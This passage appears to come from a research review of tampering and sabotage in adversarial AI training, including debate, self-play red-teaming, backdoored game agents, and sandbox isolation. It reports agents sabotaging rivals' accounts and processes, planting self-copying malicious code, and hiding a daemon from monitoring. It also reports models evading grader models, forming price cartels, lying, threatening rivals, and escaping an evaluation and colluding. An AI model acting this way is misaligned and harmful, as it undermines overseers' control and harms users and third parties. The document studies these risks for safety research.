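Self-play also produced better defenders. For a model with 14 billion parameters, it cut the success rate of disguised harmful requests on WildJailbreak from 74.2% to 37.2%, while training the same model on a fixed set of attacks cut it only to 50.5%. Another model answered 93.6% of harmless requests with private reasoning, but only 52.8% without it.

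### Why the theorem covers only prompts

In the formula, the attacker can affect the score only through the prompt a. Like the debate theorems, this theorem assumes that the defender's program D receives its input, runs unchanged and returns a response, so it does not cover an attacker that stalls the defender or alters its weights.

The theorem could be extended to web pages and files by counting everything the defender reads as part of the prompt. It would still miss some tampering with inputs, because r scores the response against the material the defender received. If an attacker swapped the weather program for a repaired copy, the defender's report that it works would score well, because the report would be harmless and true of the copy.

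In Self-RedTeam, a single network plays both attacker and defender, just as one network played both provers in Kirchner and colleagues' work. This also connects the two sides in a way that the formula leaves out. Paulus and colleagues argue that sharing a network is a mistake because it mixes up the two objectives, and because a network able to write harmful attacks is bound to be unsafe as a defender.

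Their own system, AdvGame, uses separate networks and a game that is not zero-sum. One version keeps a judge that scores single responses, as in Self-RedTeam, so comparing the two systems gives a rough idea of the combined effect of those changes. On WildJailbreak, disguised harmful requests succeeded 22.3% of the time against this version and 41.1% against Self-RedTeam. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the rates were much closer, at 14.9% and 16.8%.

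### Other ways to restrict the attacker

Paulus and colleagues gave up the zero-sum reward because it can make the attacker's job too easy. Under that reward, the attacker can win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, because the defender has then neither helped nor declined properly. In AdvGame, the attacker instead has to make the defender treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. It wins if the defender complies with the harmful request or avoids answering the harmless one, and a gibberish response counts as neither.

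The systems also differ in what the attacker may write and in how they treat an attack that breaks the rules.

| System | What the attacker writes | What it sees of the defender | What happens if it breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | One tool response, some unprivileged files or one low-priority message | Trial runs, sometimes in full | Zero reward |
| Self-RedTeam | The whole prompt | Nothing before it writes | A penalty for changing the request's intent |
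| AdvGame | The whole prompt | Nothing before it writes | An attack that changes the request's meaning loses to one that does not |
| AdvGRPO | Chat messages | Earlier replies, in longer conversations | A lower score for straying from the goal or the assigned strategy |
| CoER | Text at set points in tool results | Public actions only | No payment for a failed attack in an invalid format |

In all five systems, the attacker can submit only text or images that the defender reads. None of the tests measures what would happen if an attacker stalled the defender's process or rewrote its tools.

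AdvGame's penalty for changing the meaning of a request is the strictest, but its designers deliberately train only against attacks in readable language. Two methods that write readable attacks succeeded against AdvGame's defender 7.2% and 10.0% of the time, compared with 37.2% and 40.3% against Self-RedTeam's. AdvGame's defender did slightly worse than Self-RedTeam's against a method that produces unreadable strings of characters, which AdvGame doesn't train against. Those attacks succeeded 25.3% of the time, compared with 23.4% against Self-RedTeam's.

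AdvGRPO updates the attacker and the defender in turn, keeping one frozen while the other learns. It uses GRPO, a training method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their defender answered 95.6% of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 81.2% for AdvGame's, a figure they took from Paulus and colleagues. However, the original model, which was the same for both teams, already answered 95.6% of these requests in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests and 82.4% in Paulus and colleagues'. Each defender barely changed from its starting point, so the apparent advantage probably comes from how the teams measured compliance.

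CoER lets the attacker write text only at set points in tool results, and only once at each point per task. Training the attacker and defender together reduced the attacker's success rate from 41.3% to 25.8%. The rate fell to 0.2% only after the defender had also learned from examples of stronger models completing tasks safely under attack by the trained attackers. Examples built with these attacks protected the defender better than examples built with fixed attacks.

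Restricting where the attacker can write does not by itself limit how much harm it can do. In an experiment in *CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026), the attacker could write only in a field that the tool would normally fill. Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 standard attacks so that each blended into a plausible workflow and took effect several steps later, but kept the same place, goal and tool that it aimed to misuse. This raised the success rate from 8.3% to 54.2% against one published defence and more than doubled it against two others. Training a defender against a search program that favoured such delayed attacks then cut the success rate from 36.4% to 4.2% in the paper's main tests.

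## Competitions between programs and game-playing agents

In the published red-teaming systems, an attacker can only give the defender something to read. Contests between game-playing programs are less predictable, because one program's move can trigger a calculation that the other program's author never planned for. In one early case, a program won by making its opponents run out of memory.

### The tic-tac-toe move that used up memory

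In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a contest of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, describe how one entry won many matches by crashing the other players. Most of the entries searched through possible moves. This one was a neural network bred by an evolutionary algorithm, which copies the more successful networks with random changes and drops the rest. It won like this:

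1. The network read the board and gave the coordinates of its next move. Its output used an exponential function, so a modest change inside the network could shift the chosen square by an enormous distance.
2. Some networks opened with a square extremely far from the rest of the game.
3. The opposing program enlarged its stored copy of the board to include that square.
4. The enlarged board did not fit in memory, and the program crashed.
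5. The crash forfeited the match. Evolution favoured networks that won, so it favoured this opening.

Suppose the square was 100,000 rows and 100,000 columns away, and the opponent used one byte for each square in between. The board would take up 10 billion bytes of memory, while a typical personal computer in 1997 had tens of millions. A program that stored only a list of the occupied squares would have needed a few extra bytes and kept playing.

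The move was worthless in tic-tac-toe because a piece that far away neither builds a row nor blocks one. It worked only by using up the opponent's memory. Lehman and colleagues call such moves "non-existent", but on an infinite board a referee checking only for an empty square would have accepted them. Whether this was tampering depends on the contest's rules. If they allowed any square, the network used a permitted move to overload its opponent, much as an attacker in a blockchain dispute can file a thousand false claims. Nobody had to design the attack, and the network did not need to represent its opponent's memory.

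The story is one of 32 anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues chose from 90 submissions because they were surprising. They say the move led to "a lot of wins" but give no count of matches or crashes. The anecdote therefore shows that selecting for wins can produce an attack on an opponent's compute, but not how often it does. In another anecdote, an evolved program tampered with the scoring by deleting the files that held the correct answers. The test then gave perfect scores to that program and all its competitors.

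### Confusing an opponent with strange behaviour

An opponent can also lose because of what it sees. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots trained through self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers froze the runner's network and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, with a reward only for winning. The blocker could learn from the runner's actions but could not inspect its weights.

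The new blocker never learned to stand up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without touching it. This blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner by replacing its view of the blocker with a fixed, ordinary starting position. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the contorted blocker, but its losses to the normal blocker rose from 47% to 78%. The contorted blocker had therefore been winning because the runner could see it. Moving strangely wasn't enough on its own, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time.

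The method worked less well in other games. In sumo, where falling over loses the match, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two other victims the adversary won less often than ordinary opponents did. The adversary also did poorly when the robots had simpler, four-legged bodies, because it could influence fewer of the victim's inputs.

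None of this is tampering, because the rules let a blocker lie down and the runner saw the blocker's true position. The attack resembles a misleading argument in a debate, and separating the two robots' software more strictly would not have prevented it. Writing false coordinates into the runner's sensor readings would have been tampering, even if the runner had fallen in the same way.

### Why defences keep failing against new attackers

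Retraining the runner against the contorted blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner got worse against normal blockers. Training against both kinds reduced this problem. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the original had, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

These defeats also show that the runner and its self-play partner had not reached an equilibrium, because one side could still gain by changing its strategy. The safety theorem for Self-RedTeam applies only at equilibrium, so a defender can do well against its training partner and still lose to a new opponent.

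Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, looked for a way to defend Go programs against adversarial attacks. Such programs are far better than people at Go, and an attacker can only play legal moves. They tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. An earlier attack had beaten it by getting it to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat that human players can easily learn to handle.

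KataGo's developer added positions from this attack to its training, after which it never lost to the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues retrained the attacker with 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. They then alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final defender beat the earlier attackers almost every time, yet a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power won 81% of games. Letting the defender examine more positions before each move helped, but even at 65,536 positions one attacker won 42% of games. A different type of neural network was also vulnerable.

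Training an agent against a more varied set of opponents makes it harder to attack. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) showed that an adversary could beat a self-play agent in a simple game of laser tag after less than 60% as much training as the agent had received. When they trained the agent against between 20 and 80 opponents instead, the adversary generally needed more training. However, training with 80 opponents takes 81 times as much computing power as self-play.

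In their other game, which is closer to debate, one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other has to work it out by watching. The attack failed in the original version of this game but succeeded once Czempin and Gleave let the players send each other messages chosen from 50 symbols, even though the messages had no direct effect on the game. The message channel let the adversary control more of the victim's input, and in a debate almost everything a model reads from its opponent comes through such a channel.

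More recent results are not much better. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze agents from several training methods and trained a new opponent against each. The new opponents won between 90% and 96% of the time against three of the methods, including league training, which uses a large and varied pool of opponents. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), retraining victims against three adversarial agents in the strategy game StarCraft II never converged on a working defence, and it made the victims worse at their normal task. PATROL, a published defence, stopped the attack only with one victim, one attacker, a zero-sum game and advance knowledge of the attacker. It failed when the number of attackers changed and they were retrained.

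The prompt-injection defender in CoER held up much better against a newly trained attacker, but the Go results are a reason to repeat that test with stronger attackers.

### A weakness planted before the match

Adversarial policies exploit weaknesses that training left by accident, whereas *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) studies a weakness that someone plants on purpose. In its threat model, a user gets a game-playing agent from a malicious developer, either by paying for its training or by downloading it. The user can inspect the program's structure but cannot tell from the numbers inside its neural network what the agent will do.

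The developer first trains a network to lose as quickly as possible, by reversing the usual reward and adding a penalty for every time step. The developer then writes a simple program that plays to win until its opponent performs a trigger action, and plays to lose from then on. This program would be easy to detect because its code contains an explicit test for the trigger, so the developer records many of its games and trains a single neural network to imitate them. The network has a memory, so it can keep losing after the trigger has ended. It receives no signal that the trigger has occurred and has to recognise the trigger from the opponent's movements.

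In the main tests, the trigger was staying still for a short time. Wang and colleagues ran 1,000 games in each of four settings and then tried to remove the backdoor by retraining the victim on 1,000 normal games.

| Game | Victim's wins, no trigger | Victim's wins, trigger | Victim's losses, no trigger | Victim's losses, trigger | Wins with trigger after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to a finish line, four-legged robots | 49.9% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 73.8% | 39.0% |
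| Race to a finish line, humanoid robots | 47.1% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| Runner against blocker | 49.9% | 17.0% | 50.1% | 83.0% | 23.8% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 34.4% | 22.5% |

The trigger cut the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. But in the humanoid race, the victim also lost less often, because 69.3% of triggered games ended in a tie. A longer trigger had more effect but was easier to notice. In the four-legged race, the victim won 40.9% of games after a pause of five time steps and 5.0% after a pause of 100.

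Without the trigger, the victim played about as well as a normal agent in three of the four settings and somewhat worse in sumo, so an ordinary test would probably not have exposed the backdoor. Retraining removed only part of the backdoor, and another 500 passes through the training data made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the network does not unlearn its response because the trigger so rarely appears in normal games.

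Planting the backdoor tampers with the victim's learning, because the developer secretly departs from the training the user asked for. Acting out the trigger later is a legal move. In the weather dispute, a proposer that had influenced the critic's training could put a harmless phrase in its argument and cause the critic to concede. Isolating the two models during the debate would not prevent this, because the tampering would already have happened in training.

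### Steering how an opponent learns

An agent can also affect its opponent's learning through the way it plays. In ordinary training, each player treats the other as fixed when working out how to improve. In opponent shaping, a player anticipates that the other will learn from the game and chooses its own behaviour partly to steer that learning. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2018) proposed the best-known version in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. When each player has a single adjustable number, the first player's update is

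θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ [ ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂) ]

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that determine how each player behaves, and V₁ and V₂ are their expected rewards. The first player's learning step size is δ, and the second player's is η.

The first term in the brackets, ∂V₁/∂θ₁, is the ordinary gradient, which measures how much the first player would gain by changing its own behaviour while the opponent stayed the same.

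The rest is the shaping term. The opponent's predicted change to θ₂ is η ∂V₂/∂θ₂, the step that most improves its own reward. The factor ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ measures how the first player's behaviour alters that step, and ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much the first player gains or loses when θ₂ changes. The product of these two factors and η is the benefit of pushing the opponent's next update in a useful direction. For neural networks, θ₁ and θ₂ are long lists of weights and the derivatives become vectors and a matrix, but the terms have the same meaning.

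For example, let b be the share of the proposer's programs that contain a bug, and e the critic's effort, measured as its chance of catching one. The proposer earns a point for every bug that gets through, so V₁ = b(1 − e). The critic earns a point for every bug it catches and loses e²/2 for its effort, so V₂ = be − e²/2. Suppose b is 0.6, e is 0.5 and η is 1. The ordinary term is 1 − e, or 0.5, which on its own would lead the proposer to submit more bugs. In the shaping term, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ is −b, or −0.6, and the mixed second derivative of V₂ is 1, so the term is −0.6. The total is −0.1, so a proposer that shapes its opponent would submit slightly fewer bugs, because more bugs would lead the critic to increase its effort.

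This is not tampering by the definition used here, because the critic still learns from true results using its own update rule, and the proposer affects it only by choosing which programs to submit. Changing η, the labels or the critic's reward would be tampering. Shaping can also benefit both sides. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two of Foerster and colleagues' learners learned to cooperate by copying each other's last move, while ordinary learners mostly betrayed each other.

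Even so, shaping could weaken oversight by keeping a critic poorly trained. Training that rewards a model only for the current match does not directly reward holding back, since the benefit comes in later matches. That changes if the reward covers many matches, or if the model's update is calculated through the opponent's learning step. Irving and colleagues' safeguard for shared activations blocks a similar route.

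### Attacks that more training cannot fix

Training against an adversary helps only if the victim can respond. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) examines the usual method, in which the adversary minimises the victim's reward and the victim maximises it. In games that are not zero-sum, the adversary may choose an action that ruins the result for both players. If every reply to that action scores badly, the victim learns nothing useful. An opponent that could crash the critic during training would create the same problem, because a crashed critic cannot improve its result by arguing differently.

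*When Actions Disappear* (2026) comes closer to measuring real tampering. Its adversary removes some of a self-play agent's available moves, mostly in small poker games. Choosing which moves to remove did more damage than removing them at random, and the gap grew with the size of the game, from 2.2 times the damage in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. The victims did not recover with further training, and the attack also worked on agents other than the one it was built for.

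A debater that removed its opponent's moves would be tampering with the other side's code, for instance by disabling the tool that the critic uses to run tests. The poker results suggest that disabling one well-chosen tool could do far more harm than a random fault. But the experimenters gave the adversary the power to remove moves, so the results cannot show whether an agent would find a way to do this itself.

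### Programming tournaments between language models

Language models now compete by writing programs as well as by playing games directly. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) ran 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds each between eight models in six games, including poker, tank combat and a survival game with snakes.

In each round, a model has up to 30 turns to edit its own codebase in a separate container, a sealed-off software environment. It cannot see its opponent's code. The system then copies both codebases into another container, the arena, and usually runs the game 1,000 times to pick a winner. It also copies the game logs back into each model's codebase. A model's only memory of earlier rounds is these logs and any notes it left in its files.

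Before the match, each program must pass a check that it is ready to run. If only one passes, that side wins the round, and if neither does, the round is a tie. As in the 1997 contest, a side can therefore win because its opponent's program does not work, so the rule would reward sabotage if sabotage were possible. The invalid programs that Yang and colleagues describe came from models breaking their own code by mistake.

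The goal of Core War, one of the six games, is to disable the opponent. Two programs share a simulated memory, and each tries to stop the other from running by overwriting its instructions. This would be code tampering in a debate, but it is the intended way to win Core War. The rules allow it only within the simulated memory, so a model that altered its rival's files before the match would still be cheating.

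Yang and colleagues also tested what happens when models can read each other's code. They gave three models a read-only copy of the opponent's program from the previous round and ran ten tournaments for each pair.

| Model | Rounds won with access | Change from the normal setting | Rounds in which it looked at the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | +7.8 points | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.2% | −1.8 points | 99.3% |
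| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.7% | −5.5 points | 52.9% |

GPT-5 gained the most but looked at the code the least, so reading the code probably doesn't explain its gain. Each model played only 20 tournaments in this test, and rounds within a tournament tend to go the same way, so changes of this size could be chance. The paper names the game as Core War in its main text but as Halite, a contest for territory, in an appendix. Halite fits the scores better, because in the main results GPT-5 ranks above Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Halite and far below it in Core War.

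Reading an opponent's code is not tampering, and the rules here allowed it. The small effect may also reflect how poorly these models used information about their matches. For six of the eight models, more than 65% of rounds included edits that neither the game logs nor the model's own tests supported. Newer models might benefit more from reading an opponent's code.

The CodeClash paper reports no attempt by any model to interfere with its opponent or the arena. Models sometimes edited the game logs, but only the copies in their own codebases. The lack of reported attempts is weak evidence that the models would not tamper. Separate containers kept them away from their opponents' files while they were editing, and Yang and colleagues checked the transcripts for unsupported edits, false explanations and missing tests rather than sabotage. The submitted programs did run together in the arena,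 where protection depended on how well the arena kept them apart.

### A board game with the opponent's files left open

*CheatBench* (2026) deliberately removes that separation. An agent has to win a game of chess or Go from a favourable position against a strong game engine, which the test presents as another model's agent. The agent has an hour, up to six restarts, and tools for making moves, taking notes and opening files. It has no general command line and cannot browse the web, but it can access the files that control the game and the opponent, and editing them can change how the game goes.

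There are 30 chess puzzles and 20 Go positions. The starting positions favour the agent, so an agent that edits the opponent's files should have been able to win honestly by playing well. A language model reviews each transcript for three kinds of cheating: asking the opponent for help with moves, seeking help from an outside engine, and writing to the game or opponent files. Only the third could be opponent tampering, so a single cheating rate that combined all three would overstate how often tampering occurs.

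## Observed sabotage between agents that share machines or markets

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which every agent could retaliate against tampering, unlike the game engine whose files agents can edit in CheatBench. Researchers gave three copies of one model incompatible jobs on a shared machine. Nobody had told the copies to compete, but they began to disable one another's accounts and programs.

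### Three agents and one backend

The researchers asked three agents to rewrite the same Python backend, the part of a software service that runs on a server, each in a different programming language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. Each agent worked from its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. The backend sat on a fourth virtual machine, which all three could change. At the start, no agent knew that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes with each of several Claude models. A case that Anthropic had seen in real-world deployment inspired the experiment, but the company does not describe it.

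Only one version could serve as the live backend, so an agent that deployed its own version displaced another's. Every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents then sabotaged one another while protecting their own work. They disabled rivals' accounts, ran programs that repeatedly found and stopped rivals' processes, and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work. Some of this code copied itself, and it grew more aggressive as the conflict went on. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its backend as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring program would leave it running.

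In a debate, these acts would count as tampering with compute, code and inputs. The attacks Anthropic describes took effect on the shared machine, so an agent that lost its account could still reason and write but could not deploy its work. A critic in that position could read the weather program and argue that it has a bug, but could not run the test that proves it.

### How the conflicts ended

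Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by outcome. A run ended by force if one agent settled it by locking the others out, and by passivity if all but one agent gave up. It ended in a truce if all three agreed to stop or agreed on another way to decide. The remaining runs never settled.

| Model | How its 120 runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Mostly by force or without a settlement |
| Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or without a settlement |
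| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, with some truces after a lockout |
| Mythos 5 | 98% in a truce, some of them after a lockout |

In many of the truces, the agents apologised in notes or in the messages that accompany code changes. They removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked for a human to step in.

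The 98% figure measures how the runs ended and does not show that sabotage was rare, since agents of every model had begun sabotaging one another before then. The two Mythos models often locked the others out and only later restored their access. Under a forfeit rule, a lockout just before the deadline would decide a debate even if the agent responsible apologised an hour later. Anthropic notes that models better at carrying out tasks can take forceful action more quickly but do not necessarily coordinate better.

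In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents made a truce in which they agreed to compare how well each version of the backend performed and keep the winner. The agent with the Rust version looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and in its private reasoning it warned itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". The losing agents then handed over the codebase, abandoning what their own users had asked for.

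That may be a tolerable way for colleagues to end a dispute, but debaters who did it would be colluding. A strong tendency to make peace could therefore weaken adversarial oversight too.

### Rivals mistaken for attackers

The sabotage can be read more benignly. Each agent had a legitimate task, found that something kept undoing its work, and could not tell at first whether the cause was a fault, an intruder or a colleague with different instructions. A human administrator who stops an unknown program from overwriting a live service is usually doing the right thing. Many of the agents stopped fighting once they worked out why the others were there. Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to a repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

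But this reading does not explain all of the behavior. A Mythos Preview agent considered removing the other two agents' access, while describing the idea as "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed that against an endless fight that would leave the service unusable. An Opus 4.8 agent later wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a daemon is a program that runs in the background). Hiding a program only makes sense if someone may look for it, so the cloaking is hard to explain as a repair.

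Models can also make the opposite mistake and trust a source that is deceiving them. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could have noticed the contradictions. At higher lying rates, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. If a debate relies on the victim to report tampering, the victim has to recognise real interference without reporting every fault as tampering.

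Agents can starve one another of computing resources without hostility. When Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs for a system with limited capacity, and gave them no way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. A critic's test could stall on a system overloaded in this way.

### Why the sabotage rate would differ in a debate

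The three agents had far more access than debaters normally get. At least some had full administrative control of the shared machine, whereas the published debate and red-teaming systems pass little between the two sides except text and images. Narrower access would probably reduce sabotage by leaving fewer ways to carry it out.

The incentives in a zero-sum debate might instead encourage sabotage. No judge was watching the three agents, and none of them earned a reward for beating the others. They came into conflict because their instructions could not all be followed. Debaters are opponents by design and know it from the start, so they have no misunderstanding to clear up. A losing debater would gain by stalling its opponent even if it understood that opponent perfectly.

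All three agents in each episode were copies of one model. Anthropic found that such copies often act alike even when they have many options. In a separate test, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a branch, a separate line of work on shared code. If one copy was inclined to escalate, the other two probably were too, so a mixed group might have behaved differently. Running one scenario 120 times gives a fairly precise rate for that scenario but little evidence about others.

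Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of the model as a research agent inside an AI company and found no case in which it set out on its own to compromise safety research. Yet Opus 4.8 agents sabotaged one another over a backend, which shows how much the situation can matter. The institute's result needs some caution, since the model remarked in 26.3% of the institute's trials that it might be in a test.

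The shared-machine experiment does show that current models can disable one another's accounts and processes, and that some will do so without being asked. The contests between programs had provided little direct evidence of either.

### Competing businesses in Vending-Bench Arena

The conflict between agents on the shared machine was accidental, but the testing company Andon Labs sets one up deliberately. Its *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a simulated vending-machine business for a year and scores the model on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and compete for the same customers, who nearly always buy the cheapest option. The models can trade, exchange messages and report a competitor for unfair behaviour.

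*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a simulated vending competition from July 2026 in which the models knew that their rivals were AI systems but saw only human pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost them $1.50 each, for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 complained to Sol but did not report the price cut. When Opus 5 then matched the lower price, Sol asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify it. Management never intervened in any dispute. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) also reports that Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

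None of this is opponent tampering, because no agent changed a rival's code, files or processes. Sol's complaint comes closer to judge hacking, since Sol tried to win by appealing to the referee. In a price cartel, rivals cooperate at their customers' expense, which corresponds to collusion in debate. Cartels also formed in a simpler pricing game that Anthropic ran with three to eight agents. The agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and they still matched prices to the penny without one by watching a public list.

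Other tactics were more hostile. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a plan by Claude Fable 5 to make a competitor depend on it for supplies and then dictate the competitor's prices. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 warned another agent that it and an ally had "far deeper reserves" and would outlast it in a price war. An attacker that outspends the honest party in a blockchain dispute also relies on having deeper reserves. But these moves are legal in the simulation, and they are better evidence of how models treat rivals than of whether they would break into a rival's machine.

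### Did training against hostile agents cause the misconduct?

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson links this behaviour to training. He claims that Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds after Anthropic trained it to resist adversarial agents, and that it stopped when Anthropic removed that training from Opus 4.8. If this were right, it would be the most direct evidence that competitive training makes models hostile to their rivals.

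The primary sources support only part of this claim. In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic writes that Opus 4.7 had training in "business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8. The passage does not mention cartels or threats, and gives no measure of how much the training contributed.

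The list of lies, cartels, threats and refused refunds comes from a later model. *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* (Novak, 2026) reports that Andon Labs wrote the list about Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, two months after the release of Opus 4.8. Removing the training could not have ended behaviour that Andon Labs had not yet observed, though earlier models had behaved similarly. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel in the Arena, and Anthropic's card names only Opus 4.7 as having had the training.

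In its own post, Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, and frequently threatened price wars against agents that broke the agreement. Andon Labs found no deception or attempts to gain power over competitors. According to the system card from the same day, however, Andon Labs found no clear instances of the concerning behaviour it had seen in other recent models.

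Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) extends the series to September. Together, the company's reports show the following pattern.

| Claude model | Price-fixing | Lies |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | Yes, but less often | None found |
| Fable 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 | None, after considering and rejecting it about 30 times | Yes |

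Opus 4.8 fixed prices without lying, and Opus 5.5 lied without fixing prices, so one change in training is unlikely to explain both. Some of the differences are based on few runs. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten.

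Anthropic's explanation for Opus 4.7 is plausible, and the company can compare versions of its models that outsiders never see. But the training combined business skills with resistance to hostile agents, and the card does not separate their effects or specify whether the training made models compete with one another. Much of the lying in Vending-Bench was to suppliers in solo runs, which suggests that pressure to make money can lead models to lie even without a rival. Lying was not necessary to do well, though. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average balance in the solo test, $15,515, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied.

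Good behaviour in these tests may depend partly on the consequences a model expects. When Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, its reasoning seemed to Andon Labs to be based on possible punishment, whereas an older model, Sonnet 4.5, had cited ethics. Opus 4.8 was often aware of being in a simulation. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later in the same run considered proposing it under another name. If a model holds back mainly to avoid being caught, its restraint in a monitored debate would be weak evidence of how it would behave where it expected no one to notice.

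Opus 4.8, which lacked this training, was also easier to exploit than Opus 4.7 in some ways. It sent roughly 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a worthless "membership" upgrade. It was also more vulnerable to some prompt injections. When the models operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 7.14% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.46% against Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 in a browser test, but the testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not attribute these changes to the missing training.

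A critic in a debate faces an opponent that is rewarded for misleading it, so developers still need to make models resistant to hostile agents. In May 2026, Anthropic was working on training that would restore business ability without the dishonesty. The results for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 suggest this is difficult, whatever training those two models received.

### Sabotage inside training runs

No public report appears to describe one model sabotaging another's files, tools or processes during a debate, red-teaming or other competitive training run. The known cases of sabotage between models come from experiments like Anthropic's and from a deployment incident that inspired Anthropic's experiment.

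The nearest published case involves a grader rather than a rival. While monitoring its own staff's use of Opus 4.8, Anthropic found very rare attempts by the model to get around other language models that were grading its work. In one instance, the grader was meant to stop the model from finishing too early. This happened during use rather than training, and the grader had no competing answer to defend.

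The recent incidents that Anderson reviews point towards collusion. When OpenAI's agents escaped an evaluation and attacked another company, they shared methods on a hidden message board, and he knows of no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the others. He predicts that competitive training will lead to conflict and attempts to gain power over other agents.

As with CodeClash, the lack of reported sabotage is only weak evidence, because the published systems give a model little opportunity for it. Companies also publish little about what goes wrong in their training runs, and sabotage could pass for an ordinary fault. For example, if a training program records a stalled critic as a loss and moves on to the next match, nobody has a reason to investigate the stall.

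## Isolation designs and how they have held up

Scoring a stalled critic as an ordinary loss also rewards the model that caused the stall. Designers can prevent some stalls through isolation, which uses technical barriers to ensure that each side can affect the other only in permitted ways. They can also change the scoring so that causing a stall is no longer rewarded.

Debate researchers have tested ways to protect evidence, and AI companies have written detailed rules for isolating machines. But no published debate system appears to guarantee each side its own computing power.

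### Evidence that neither side can rewrite

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested a simple way to keep false evidence out of a debate. Two models argued about a story that they could read and the judge could not. When a debater put a passage between quotation tags, a program searched the story for those exact words and labelled the passage verified or unverified. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified passages.

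With this system, AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Human judges improved from 60% to 88%. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, AI judges became less accurate because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judges did best when the debaters could quote but not argue.

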